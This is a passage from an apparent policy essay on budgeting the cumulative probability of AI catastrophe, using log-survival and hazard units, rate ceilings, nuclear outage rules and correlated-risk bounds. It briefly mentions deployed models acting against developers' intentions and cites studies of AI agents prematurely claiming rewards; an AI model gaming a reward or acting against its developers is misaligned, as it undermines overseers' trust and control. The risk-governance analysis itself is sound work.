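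The shadow price does change. A shadow price is the extra benefit that the best plan would bring if the limit were slightly looser. Let λ_A be the price per unit of probability and λ_L the price per unit of log loss. Loosening the allowance by a small amount dA adds dA/(1 − A) to the log stock, so

λ_L = (1 − A) × λ_A

Suppose the allowance is 40 percent and society would gain $6 billion from each extra percentage point. Then a hundredth of a unit of log stock is worth 0.6 times as much, or $3.6 billion. A developer who wants to raise the risk of a 5 percent run by one point needs about 1.05 hundredths and should pay about $3.8 billion. A developer whose single run takes up the whole 40 percent needs 1.67 hundredths for one more point and should pay the full $6 billion that a point of total probability is worth.

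Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, studied planning problems that restrict the joint probability of several random events. A later paper, *A Class of Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Programming Models with Joint Constraints*, credits them with showing that when the random terms are independent, the problem can be rewritten as an equivalent concave problem with no randomness. In a concave problem, any plan that small changes cannot improve is the best plan overall. A log cap on risk has the same advantage if benefits rise more and more slowly as risk increases, because −ln(1 − p) curves upwards.

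The equivalence is between two limits on the whole plan. A running account that must never go below zero can be stricter if the authority adapts later steps to what it learns. Suppose a safety test has an even chance of a good result, and the plan is to take an 80 percent risk after a good result and none after a bad one. The total risk at the outset is 40 percent, which is within the allowance. But after a good result, the gamble would use 1.609 when the account holds only 0.511, so the authority would refuse it. If the account never goes below zero on any path, the total risk stays within the allowance, but a plan within the allowance can still overdraw the account on some paths. Most people would probably be glad that the account rules out a plan like this one.

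### Reading the unit

A public limit has to make sense to voters and ministers, and few people have any feeling for a log loss of 0.511, so it makes sense to announce the allowance as a percentage. The authority can still do its accounts in logarithms and publish the share of the stock that each step uses. Under a 40 percent allowance, a 1 percent step uses 2 percent of the stock, a 5 percent step uses 10 percent, a 20 percent step uses 44 percent and a 40 percent step uses all of it. People can add and compare these shares without using logarithms.

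Log units can also make safety measures easier to compare than probabilities do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a programme that moves computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on. In one scenario, the programme cuts the risk from 75 percent under full-speed development to 51 percent. In another, it cuts the risk from 25 percent to 14 percent. The first cut is 24 points and the second is 11, so the programme seems to achieve more in the more dangerous scenario. As a share of the original probability, though, the second cut is larger, at 44 percent against 32 percent. In log units, the programme removes 49 percent of the loss in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second. Neither comparison of probabilities shows this near match, which arises because safety knowledge in the model scales the danger down by a proportion.

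### Estimates that assume survival

The log account requires each p to be conditional on survival up to that step. Using marginal risks instead can make the total far too low. Suppose ten cards are drawn without replacement from a deck of twenty that contains one fatal card. Each draw has a marginal risk of 5 percent, which adds 0.0513, so the ten draws total 0.513. The true total is ln 2, or 0.693, because the conditional risk rises with each draw. By the tenth it is 1 in 11, which adds 0.0953. Jorgensen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the dangers on different roads are independent, so surviving one road does not change the risk on the next.

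The condition is easiest to meet for a decision about the present. An assessor who studies a training run the week before it starts knows that the world has survived so far, so the estimate already takes survival into account. It is harder to set charges years ahead. For a run in 2035, assessors in 2027 have to imagine eight years without a catastrophe and ask what people would then know about their AI systems. When two runs take place in the same month, the estimate for one of them must assume that the other has caused no catastrophe.

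If the authority adapts its plans to test results, it must condition its risk estimates on more than survival. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) certifies the risk from AI agents that work through a task milestone by milestone, including in deployments that adapt as they go. Its guarantee holds only if the agent's chance of passing each milestone stays within the audited figure given any complete history, including earlier failures. An AI allowance would similarly require reassessing a planned run after every surprising test.

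An authority that has only marginal estimates can still use the log account by charging for the worst case. If a step's marginal risk is q and the account guarantees survival of at least S before it, the probability of reaching the step and then suffering a catastrophe there is at most q. The conditional risk is therefore at most q/S, and the safe charge is

−ln(1 − q/S) = ln S − ln(S − q)

Each such charge lowers guaranteed survival from S to S − q, as adding probabilities does. With q at 5 percent and an allowance of 40 percent, the charges rise from 0.0513 for the first step to 0.0800 for the eighth, which empties the account, as the eighth step would under adding. The charges are set for the worst case, which is the card game, where the second draw has a conditional risk of 5/95, or 1 in 19. If evidence later shows that a step's conditional risk is only 5 percent, the authority can charge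 0.0513 for it and leave the rest of the account unchanged.

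## Counting the stock as hazard added over time

The log account works well for risks that come in steps, such as training runs. But a company that keeps a powerful model in service runs some risk continuously, with no natural division into steps. Economists and engineers describe this kind of risk with a hazard rate, λ. If no catastrophe has happened yet, the probability of one in the next short interval dt is about λ × dt.

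A hazard rate is measured per unit of time, so it can be greater than 1. In the scenario Gan uses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard rate reaches 1.20 a month at the end of development. A full month at that rate would carry a risk of about 70 percent, not 120 percent.

The total risk over a longer span follows from the survival product, applied to one short interval at a time:

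S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − λ dt)

Survival therefore falls at the rate λS. Dividing by S gives the proportional fall, which is the change in ln S:

d(ln S)/dt = −λ

Adding this up from the start to a date T, with S equal to 1 at the start, gives

S(T) = e^(−H) and P = 1 − e^(−H)

Here P is the total probability of catastrophe and H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate integrated over time. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a P of about 11 percent. When risk builds up smoothly, H equals the log survival loss, so a 40 percent allowance again corresponds to a stock of 0.511.

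### Adding across months and companies

Like log charges, hazard does not depend on the reporting period. A deployed model with a steady risk of 5 percent a year adds 0.0513 a year to the account whether the company reports yearly, monthly or daily.

Another advantage of hazard is that an authority can divide it by cause at any moment. If two companies have hazard rates λ₁ and λ₂, the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in the next short interval dt is λ₁dt + λ₂dt, minus the probability that both do. If the accidents have separate triggers, the probability of both is λ₁λ₂dt², which becomes negligible relative to the other terms as the interval shrinks, so the industry's hazard rate is λ₁ + λ₂. This sum is correct only if each rate is conditional on no company having caused a catastrophe so far, and a single event that involves both companies is counted only once.

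Gan (2026) adds hazards this way for three competing companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Their combined risk is 75 percent, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Each company contributes 0.462, which would be a 37 percent risk if it were the only company. Adding the three hazards and converting the total to a probability gives 75 percent, while adding the three 37 percent risks gives an impossible 111 percent.

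The paper divides the industry's hazard by the number of companies, so a fourth company working at the same speed would leave the total unchanged. Gan describes this as a normalization that isolates the effect of competition, not as an estimate of how a new company changes the danger. If a fourth company added its own 0.462 of hazard, the total risk would rise to 84 percent. An authority would have to decide whether a new company adds to the total hazard before it could share out an allowance.

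In the same paper's scenario, each company takes account of only a third of the hazard its own research adds, and the race ends in a 75 percent risk. If each took account of all of it while still competing to arrive first, the risk would be 33 percent. If they all followed the research pace that maximizes their joint payoff, it would be 6 percent. Charging companies for the hazard they add would therefore reduce the risk in this scenario, but competition would still push them to go much faster than they would if they set the pace together.

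### State risk, step risk and safety knowledge

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, both by Gan, use the same equation for the hazard rate. With G for safety knowledge, since S already stands for survival, it is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−G)

F is the capability of the best model. It runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. v is the pace at which F rises.

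The term h(F) is state risk, which builds up with time spent at a given level of capability. The longer a deployed model stays in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The term k(F) × v is step risk, which comes with each advance in capability because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. Over a short interval dt, step risk adds k(F) × v × dt. Since v × dt is the capability gained, a given advance adds the same step risk whether it takes a week or a year. Gan credits the distinction between state and step risk to Bostrom.

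Slowing down therefore increases state risk. Suppose that state risk and step risk each contribute 0.693 to a total of 1.386, and that safety research achieves nothing. If development takes twice as long at every level, state risk doubles to 1.386 while step risk stays at 0.693. The total rises to 2.079, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent.

Delay helps only if people learn something useful in the meantime, which the factor e^(−G) represents. Each increase of 0.693 in G, the measure of safety knowledge, halves both kinds of risk at every later level of capability. An early month of safety research is therefore worth more than a late one, unless the knowledge goes out of date or stronger models make later research much more productive.

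### What the scenarios give

Both papers take their main numbers from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which development at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this is state risk. At full speed, development crosses the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, and three quarters of the hazard falls in that half. Over the 18 months, the hazard rate climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month.

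Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, so Gan chooses a value that fits another judgment from the same example, that regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. The existing model adds 0.018 of hazard during the pause, and the year's research multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk. At this value, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Research is highly productive in these scenarios because Gan has assumed that a one-year pause would work well.

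The cuts from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* come from a programme that does not slow capability research. At full speed, half the computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The extra computing power for safety comes only from the customers' share, and customers may lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months.

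Timing explains a good part of the result. Keeping safety's share of computing power constant, with the same loss to customers, leaves a 58 percent risk instead of 51 percent. The better programme starts by devoting more than a third of computing power to safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability range. Early research protects almost everything that follows, and customers lose less early on because models are weaker and computing power is scarcer.

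*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a much larger sacrifice, in which the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. That supply quadruples during the year, so the company can then repeat the full-speed development path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to safety research, and customers receive nothing for 30 months. The remaining risk is 2 percent if safety research is as productive as the fitted value, and 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive.

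These are scenario results that follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's equations, not forecasts. For these results, both papers assume that early safety knowledge keeps its full value for later models, that the danger ends when capability reaches the top of the range, and that the company obeys the rules. If safety research achieved nothing, one of the slower plans in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

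### When the danger comes all at once

In Gan's model, capability rises smoothly, so hazard does too. A real company may take most of its risk in a single moment, for example when it first switches on a new model. Suppose that moment carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A hazard total that counts jumps rises by 0.20, the conditional probability of catastrophe at that moment, while the log survival loss rises by −ln 0.8, or about 0.223.

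The two differ because 0.20 of hazard does less damage when it comes in several smaller pieces.

| Number of equal pieces | Risk of each piece | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 5% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 81.8% |
| No limit | Approaches zero | 81.9% |

The last row is e^(−0.20), the survival probability under a smooth hazard. The total risk is then 18.1 percent, about two points less than with the single jump.

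A formula called the product integral covers both cases. Cut the whole span into tiny intervals and let dH be the hazard added in each one. Survival is the product of all the factors (1 − dH). Where hazard is smooth, every dH shrinks towards zero as the intervals get shorter, and the factors multiply to an exponential. At a jump, dH stays the same size however short the interval is, so its factor remains as it is. If H꜀ is the smooth part of the hazard and J₁, J₂ and so on are the jumps, then

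S = e^(−H꜀) × (1 − J₁) × (1 − J₂) × …

Suppose a company keeps a model in service for four years at a hazard rate of 0.05 a year and carries out two training runs with sudden risks of 20 and 5 percent. The survival probability is 0.819 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.622, so the total risk is 37.8 percent. The hazard total, including the sudden risks, is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.45. Putting 0.45 into 1 − e^(−H) gives only 36.2 percent, because that formula treats the sudden risks as if they were spread smoothly over time.

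This error could lead a regulator to allow too much risk. If a regulator with a 40 percent allowance set a limit of 0.511 on a hazard total that counted jumps, a company could take a single gamble with a 51.1 percent chance of catastrophe. For a total H of at most 1, the true risk lies between 1 − e^(−H), when all the hazard is smooth, and H, when it all comes in one jump.

Adding period risks treats each period as a single jump in the integrated hazard. Replacing each jump J in the integrated hazard with −ln(1 − J) gives the log survival loss. An authority can therefore count continuous activities as hazard rate multiplied by time, count sudden ones as −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm, and add the results. A training run with a 20 percent risk then uses 0.223 units of the stock, whether the danger comes in one moment or over three months.

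### Capping the rate and keeping no total

Under the AI Futures Project's rate ceiling, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a specific upcoming period, and the government would cap that risk. The Project calls this its best guess at the ideal regulatory regime, though it needs more preparation than the Project's simpler proposals.

There is a good case for a rate ceiling. Capabilities may change so quickly that a risk estimate for next month is much more useful than one for five years ahead. The government can tighten or relax the ceiling as conditions change, and the AI Futures Project suggests doing so in response to China's regulation. A rate ceiling also prevents one company from using up an allowance that others were counting on, and it keeps an assessor's mistake in one month from distorting the account for years. Its defenders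 can add that risk the world has already survived can no longer hurt anyone.

The total still matters, and the AI Futures Project's example shows how easy it is to lose track of. In its post, the project puts the risk under regulation at around 40 percent and converts this, for three companies, to an average of roughly 1 percent per month, without showing the arithmetic. The most natural reading is 1 percent for each company in each month, conditional on no catastrophe so far. The table below applies that reading to three lengths of development.

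| Length of development | Company-months | Sum of risks | Compounded risk | Monthly risk per company that gives 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 54 | 54% | 41.9% | 0.94% |
| 24 months | 72 | 72% | 51.5% | 0.71% |
| 30 months | 90 | 90% | 59.5% | 0.57% |

The 18-month figure comes close to 40 percent, so the authors may have compounded the risks over that span. But development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulation is meant to slow it down. The post also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which suggests that development could take as long as 30 months. At 1 percent per company per month, the total risk would then be almost 60 percent. If the 1 percent referred to the whole industry, the total would be 16.5 percent over 18 months and 26 percent over 30, both well below 40 percent.

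The 1 percent is also an average. The AI Futures Project expects less risk early on and more later, so it would set the monthly maximum above 1 percent. Companies could then add more total risk than the average implies, unless something else limited them.

In Gan's scenario, a ceiling on hazard could permit a plan with a total risk of 77 percent while ruling out one with a risk of 15 percent. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent per company, and development may last at most 30 months. If hazard stayed at the ceiling throughout, the total risk would be 77.2 percent, slightly more than at full speed. Another plan starts with a 12-month pause, moves the computing power from capability research to safety, and then repeats the full-speed path. It cuts the total risk to 15 percent, but its hazard briefly exceeds the ceiling near the end.

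Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly. It would accept the pause under a 40 percent allowance and reject the plan that stayed at the ceiling. It would also let a company use the entire 0.511 in a single week, too quickly for anyone to notice errors in the estimates. A rate ceiling helps protect against that, so an authority has good reason to use both.

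### How long a ceiling lasts

If hazard stays at a constant ceiling c, it adds c × t over a time t. The allowance A runs out when this reaches −ln(1 − A), so

t = −ln(1 − A)/c

With three companies at 1 percent a month each, c is 0.0302 a month. A 40 percent allowance lasts 17 months, a 75 percent allowance lasts 46 months and a 99 percent allowance lasts less than 13 years. Any constant ceiling above zero eventually lets enough hazard build up to exhaust any allowance below 100 percent. With a low ceiling, this may take too long to matter. At a ceiling of one in 10,000 a year, the limit in UK nuclear regulation, a 40 percent allowance would last about 5,100 years.

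The world has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if H, the total hazard added over all future time, is finite, because the survival probability is e^(−H). Similarly, the chance of surviving an endless series of sudden risks, each below 100 percent, stays above zero if and only if the risks have a finite sum. An infinite sum makes the log survival loss infinite, because −ln(1 − p) is never smaller than p. If the sum is finite, the risks eventually fall below one half, where −ln(1 − p) is less than 2p, so the log loss is also finite.

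A hazard rate can fall towards zero and still have an infinite total. If the rate after t years is 0.05/(1 + t) per year, cumulative hazard is 0.05 × ln(1 + t), which grows without limit but takes about 27,000 years to use up a 40 percent allowance. If the rate instead starts at 0.05 per year and halves every seven years, the total over all time is 0.505, and the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is 39.6 percent. A ceiling on the rate that falls on this timetable would keep the world within a 40 percent allowance indefinitely.

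A finite total can still be far too large. The results in Gan's papers count hazard only until capability reaches the top of the range, on the assumption that AI still under control at that point can help keep its successors safe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also considers a case in which the final model's state risk persists in full after development and then declines as safety knowledge grows. For the plan with a constant share for safety, 82 percent of the cumulative hazard then comes after development is complete. That plan carries a 58 percent risk up to completion, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.86. If this is 18 percent of the total, the total is about 4.8 and the chance of survival is less than 1 percent. An AI allowance that ended with development would leave out most of this hazard.

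### Outage budgets at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants already limit added hazard over time when safety equipment is out of service. The danger is damage to the reactor core, and the hazard rate is the core damage frequency, measured per reactor-year. The plants' regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual for inspectors, gives this formula:

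added probability = (frequency with equipment out − frequency with no maintenance) × hours out ÷ 8,760

The last number is the number of hours in a year. If losing a pump raises the frequency by one in 10,000 a year, a 30-day outage adds a probability of about eight in a million. At this size, the difference between a hazard and a probability is negligible.

A plant normally has a fixed time to repair a piece of equipment before it must shut the reactor down. Under the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for changing a plant's licence, the operator may extend this limit by calculating a new one from the plant's current risk. The operator must recalculate the limit before any planned change that would raise the risk. After an unexpected failure, it must recalculate within 12 hours or the original repair time, whichever is shorter. If the new limit has already passed,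 the plant must begin shutting down.

Such a budget runs out sooner if a second failure adds to the risk. As an invented example, suppose the limit on added probability is 8.2 in a million, which the lost pump alone would use up in 30 days. After ten days, a third of the budget is gone. If a second failure then triples the added frequency, the rest lasts 6.7 days instead of 20, and the deadline moves from day 30 to day 17.

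The calculated time can never exceed 30 days, however small the added risk. This cap protects against errors in the risk model, much as a rate ceiling would protect an AI allowance. Operators also have to take protective measures before the time runs out. In questions about the draft guidance, NRC staff put the threshold for these measures at 10 percent of the calculated time, or three days into a 30-day outage. The inspectors' manual uses thresholds of one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 to grade how serious a plant's mistake in assessing or managing risk was, not to set the length of the outage.

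The rules have also become stricter about failures with a shared cause. The NRC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee* (2007) record that staff did not then require operators to shorten the calculated time in case similar equipment was about to fail too. Under the later template, if operators have not established the extent of the problem within the normal repair time, they must either include that extra risk or take measures to protect the remaining equipment.

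Each outage has its own limit, so a plant could stay within every limit and still build up a large total risk over the years. The programme therefore tracks the risk accumulated from all the extensions and requires periodic review. An AI authority that gave each training run a separate budget would similarly need to track the total risk across runs.

The nuclear system is easier to run for two reasons. It counts only the risk an outage adds to a baseline society has already accepted, while an AI allowance has to cover the whole risk. Nuclear operators also have detailed models of their plants. At the South Texas Project, the pilot plant, staff could look up the results for about 20,000 combinations of out-of-service equipment. AI assessors have nothing comparable. The AI Futures Project points out that an outside risk report by the evaluation group METR contains no quantitative risk estimates.

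## When risks share a cause or the hazard is unknown

The AI Futures Project proposes that assessors study one company at a time, which produces marginal risk estimates. An exact account in log or hazard units needs estimates conditional on survival. If the companies' risks share a cause, using marginal estimates in such an account can make the total badly wrong.

### The range of possible totals

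Suppose three companies have marginal risks of 10, 15 and 20 percent over the next year. If no two of them can fail in the same history, the total risk is 45 percent. If the two safer companies fail only in histories where the riskiest one fails too, the total is 20 percent. In general,

largest qᵢ ≤ P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ the smaller of q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ and 1

The total risk is at least 20 percent, because a catastrophe happens whenever the riskiest source causes one. It is at most 45 percent, the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). If failures are independent, the total is 38.8 percent, but other relationships between them can give other totals in that range.

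No formula can narrow this range without more information. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, proves this by building the extreme cases. Each event is a strip laid over a line of length 1, with the strip's length equal to the event's probability. The length covered is the chance of at least one event. Strips laid end to end cover the sum of their lengths, while stacked strips cover only the length of the longest. Three companies at 1 percent a month for 18 months make 54 risks, so the chance of at least one event could be anywhere from 1 to 54 percent.

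Knowing how likely the events are to happen together can lower the upper limit. Baker and Toomey (2016), in *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, study power grids where solar panels can push the voltage too high at several points at once. For n events, they take the sum of the separate probabilities and subtract n − 1 times the probability that all n happen together. With three companies at 20 percent each and a 5 percent chance that all three fail, the upper limit falls from 60 to 50 percent. If the joint probability is unknown, they use the smallest value that the separate risks allow, which is zero unless those risks add up to more than n − 1, or 200 percent for three companies.

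Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, report an estimate of such an overlap for a site with two nearly identical nuclear reactors. Each has a core damage frequency of 1.25 in 10,000 per year of operation, and about a tenth of that comes from accidents that damage both. Adding the two frequencies therefore overstates the chance of damage to at least one reactor by about 5 percent. Treating the reactors as independent would give almost the same total as adding the frequencies, but would make accidents that damage both look about 800 times rarer than estimated. The overlap also varies with the cause, and in their model both reactors always fail together in the strongest earthquakes.

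Data on joint failures were scarce, so the team used generic coupling factors, which set how likely a fault in one reactor is to affect its twin. They deliberately chose high values, 0.2 for most shared equipment failures and 1 for several other kinds. An AI authority should not copy this, because an AI allowance limits the chance of any accident happening, and a high coupling factor gives an optimistic estimate of that chance. If each reactor's own risk is fixed, stronger coupling makes a double accident more likely but makes it less likely that there will be any accident. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that an assumption that is conservative for one question can give optimistic answers to another.

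### One coin toss for the whole programme

The most plausible common cause of AI catastrophes is that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, may be harder than people think. In a simple model, each company's work in one month is a draw. With probability one half, alignment is hard and every draw carries a 2 percent risk. Otherwise, no draw carries any risk. An assessor who doesn't know which is true gives each draw a marginal risk of 1 percent.

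After 54 draws, the true total is

½ × (1 − 0.98⁵⁴) = 33.2 percent

Compounding the 1 percent average gives 41.9 percent, and adding it gives 54 percent.

| Draws | Adding the average | Compounding the average | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18% | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| 36 | 36% | 30.4% | 25.8% |
| 54 | 54% | 41.9% | 33.2% |
| 108 | 100% (capped) | 66.2% | 44.4% |

Compounding the average overstates the total risk because it assumes that a new coin toss before every draw decides whether alignment is hard, when a single toss decides it for the whole programme. Half of all possible histories are safe however many draws the companies make, so the total risk can never exceed 50 percent.

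The log account gives the right answer if the assessor supplies conditional estimates. These start at 1 percent and fall with each safe draw, reaching 0.82 percent after 18 and 0.51 percent for the fifty-fourth. The charges add up to 0.404, which converts to a cumulative risk of 33.2 percent.

With an allowance of 40 percent, the choice of estimate matters greatly. The table also includes an authority that assumes the worst, so it counts every draw as a 2 percent risk and compounds those risks.

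| Estimate the authority uses | Draws permitted | Total risk | Risk if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every time, compounded | 25 | 19.8% | 39.7% |
| 1% average, added | 40 | 27.7% | 55.4% |
| 1% average, compounded | 50 | 31.8% | 63.6% |
| Conditional on survival | 79 | 39.9% | 79.7% |

Conditional estimates permit almost twice as many draws as adding probabilities does, within the same 40 percent limit. But if alignment turns out to be hard, 79 draws end in catastrophe four times out of five. An allowance of 60 percent would never run out. A limit on total probability averages over what people don't know, so it can permit very high risk in the bad case.

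Gan takes a stricter approach to a similar unknown, the productivity of safety research, and counts a regulator's promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out. Applied to this example, that standard allows 25 draws. An authority that wants this protection has to write it into the allowance, because a limit on the average won't provide it.

### Why an uncertain hazard lowers the total

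The same pattern appears whenever the cumulative hazard, H, is uncertain. The probability of survival is then the average of e^(−H) over the values that H might take, and

average of e^(−H) ≥ e^(−average of H)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and it follows from the shape of the curve. Let m be the average of H. Because e^(−H) curves upwards, it never falls below the straight line that touches it at m:

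e^(−H) ≥ e^(−m) × (1 − (H − m))

Averaging both sides removes the term H − m, whose average is zero, and leaves the inequality.

In the example, H after 54 draws is either 0 or 1.091 with equal probability, so its average, m, is 0.545. Average survival is 66.8 percent, but using the average H gives a survival probability of 58.0 percent. The gap is roughly e^(−m) times half the variance of H, so it grows with the uncertainty. Here the approximation gives 8.6 percentage points, close to the actual 8.8.

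Uncertainty about safety research has the same effect. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause leaves a 40 percent risk if research is as productive as the fitted value implies, but the risk stays at about 75 percent if research achieves nothing. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should put the risk at about 58 percent. Averaging the two hazards and converting the result to a probability gives about 61 percent.

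So an authority that compounds its average estimate overestimates the cumulative risk, provided the draws would be independent if it knew how hard alignment was. They aren't independent in the card game without replacement, where each harmless card drawn makes the next draw more dangerous.

### What safe draws reveal

If alignment is hard, 54 safe draws in a row have a probability of only 33.6 percent. If it is easy, they are certain. Surviving them is therefore evidence that it is easy:

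P(hard, given 54 safe draws) = 0.336 / (0.336 + 1) = 25 percent

The risk of the next draw is a quarter of 2 percent, or about 0.5 percent. Statisticians use the same calculation to estimate the failure rate of a self-driving car that has driven a number of miles without a fatality.

The estimated risk can fall even if the AI systems don't improve. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) gives the general rule that the hazard of a mixed population is the average of its components' hazards, weighted by each component's share of the survivors. In its model, the population's hazard falls at first and rises later, even though some items fail at a constant rate and the rest have a hazard that rises with age.

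More capable models can cause a similar late rise in risk in the AI example. Suppose that after 54 safe draws a much stronger model arrives, and each draw with it carries a 10 percent risk if alignment is hard. The next draw then has a risk of 2.5 percent, up from the original 1 percent, even though the chance that alignment is hard has halved.

Establishing safety through survival is also slow. Bringing the risk of the next draw down to 0.01 percent would take 262 safe draws, or more than seven years with three companies, and the total risk of attempting them is almost 50 percent. Aviation engineers faced the same difficulty in the 1990s. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites their conclusion that showing very high reliability requires some evidence other than safe operation.

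How far the estimate should fall depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) argues for drawing conservative conclusions about catastrophic failures, because the only data anyone collects on them are failure-free. One way to do this is conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every set of prior beliefs that fits what the assessor can justify and takes the most pessimistic result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses it to find the lowest defensible probability that software will complete its next m tasks without failing.

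The method suits the alignment example. Suppose an assessor will say only that the chance of no risk is at least 50 percent, and has no idea how large the risk would be otherwise. After 54 safe draws, the highest defensible risk for the next draw is 0.51 percent, almost the same as before. If the assessor puts the chance of no risk at only 10 percent, the figure is 2.0 percent.

Both results assume that each draw is a fair and independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax this assumption for software in safety-critical systems. In one example, an assessor is 75 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor suspects that the test results are correlated, the guaranteed confidence first rises as a run of successes grows, but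 eventually falls, because a very long run starts to favour a worse explanation, such as tests that were too easy or a checking procedure that misses failures.

When a system might be perfect, safe tests can't lower confidence that it is, but they can't raise that confidence to certainty. No number of successes can distinguish a perfect system from an unreliable one whose tests either all succeed or all fail. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who starts out 70 percent confident of perfection and gives positive correlation a 10 percent chance can never become more than 87.5 percent confident.

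The AI counterpart of an easy test is a model too weak to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is easy, a 25 percent chance that it is hard and every draw carries a 2 percent risk, and a 25 percent chance that it is hard but poses no danger until much stronger models arrive. After 54 safe draws, the chance that alignment is hard has fallen from 50 to 40 percent, while the chance of the delayed danger has risen from 25 to 30 percent. If hard alignment always meant a 2 percent risk per draw, the chance that it is hard would have fallen to 25 percent.

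### Refunds for risks already survived

After 54 safe draws, a company could ask the authority to correct its past charges. Its lawyers might argue that if the chance that alignment is hard is only 25 percent, then each earlier draw carried a 0.5 percent risk, and the account should record that figure.

The authority should refuse to re-enter all 54 draws at 0.5 percent. Doing so would reduce the amount used from 0.404 to 0.272, implying a total of 23.8 percent instead of the true 33.2 percent. The original charges already fell as the safe draws accumulated, so a refund would count those draws twice.

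Regular refunds would also stop the allowance from limiting anything. If the authority re-entered every past draw at the latest estimate, the amount used would peak at about 0.276, after roughly 63 draws, and then shrink. The stock of 0.511 would never run out, although the total risk passes 40 percent at the eightieth draw. And if survival alone justified refunds, the authority would have to cancel every charge, because no draw that people survived caused a catastrophe.

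The authority should treat bad news the same way. If researchers discover after 54 draws that alignment is hard, it should count 2 percent against the allowance for each later draw and leave the old entries alone, because they record the risk people accepted on the evidence they had. But if an assessor overlooked a test result that was available at the time, the authority should correct the entry, because it understated the risk on the evidence then available. Whether to permit more risk because the world has survived this long is a separate decision.

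### What assessors can supply

Adding the probabilities requires the least information from assessors, because it needs only marginal estimates. Salako's result means that no lower total is guaranteed to be safe on that information. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends the same approach for engineering models in general. When nobody can defend a particular model of dependence, it recommends keeping the separate probabilities and calculating the limits over every joint pattern consistent with them. The drawback in the alignment example is having to stop after 40 draws instead of 79.

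Conditional estimates avoid that drawback but require a judgement about how the failures are related. An authority could get one by asking assessors for the probability that alignment is hard, and for the risk of each draw if it is hard and if it is not. In the example, those three numbers are enough to calculate every later charge.

The authority would also have to be careful about how it combines assessors' estimates. The AI Futures Project suggests a weighted average, with the same weights for every company. Suppose half the assessors are sure that each draw carries a 2 percent risk and half are sure that it carries none. If their weights stay equal, the average is still 1 percent after 54 safe draws. To get the estimate conditional on those safe draws, the authority has to move weight towards the optimists after each one, until the pessimists have a quarter of it after the 54th. Few regulators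 would be comfortable doing that, and they would have a reason to do it slowly, because the danger could be delayed.

There is some evidence that researchers can measure conditional risks for ordinary AI behaviour. Bouke describes two studies that used tens of thousands of AI agent runs to estimate how likely an agent is, at each step, to claim a reward too early if it has not already done so. Such estimates require a record of what happened at each attempt, which most evaluations don't keep. Premature claims are also common and harmless, so researchers can observe thousands of them. Nobody can do this for catastrophes, which is why the AI Futures Project rejects after-the-fact assessment.

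There is even less evidence about how AI failures overlap. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers much smaller disasters, such as a fault in one model that raises costs for all its users at once. Insurers have mature methods for modelling such shared shocks, but no record of AI losses from which to estimate how strongly those losses are linked, so the paper relies on comparisons with cloud outages and similar events. Assessment practice is also underdeveloped. AIGI's *gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025), from an AI governance group at Oxford, observes that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies, while society accepts the risk from all of them together.

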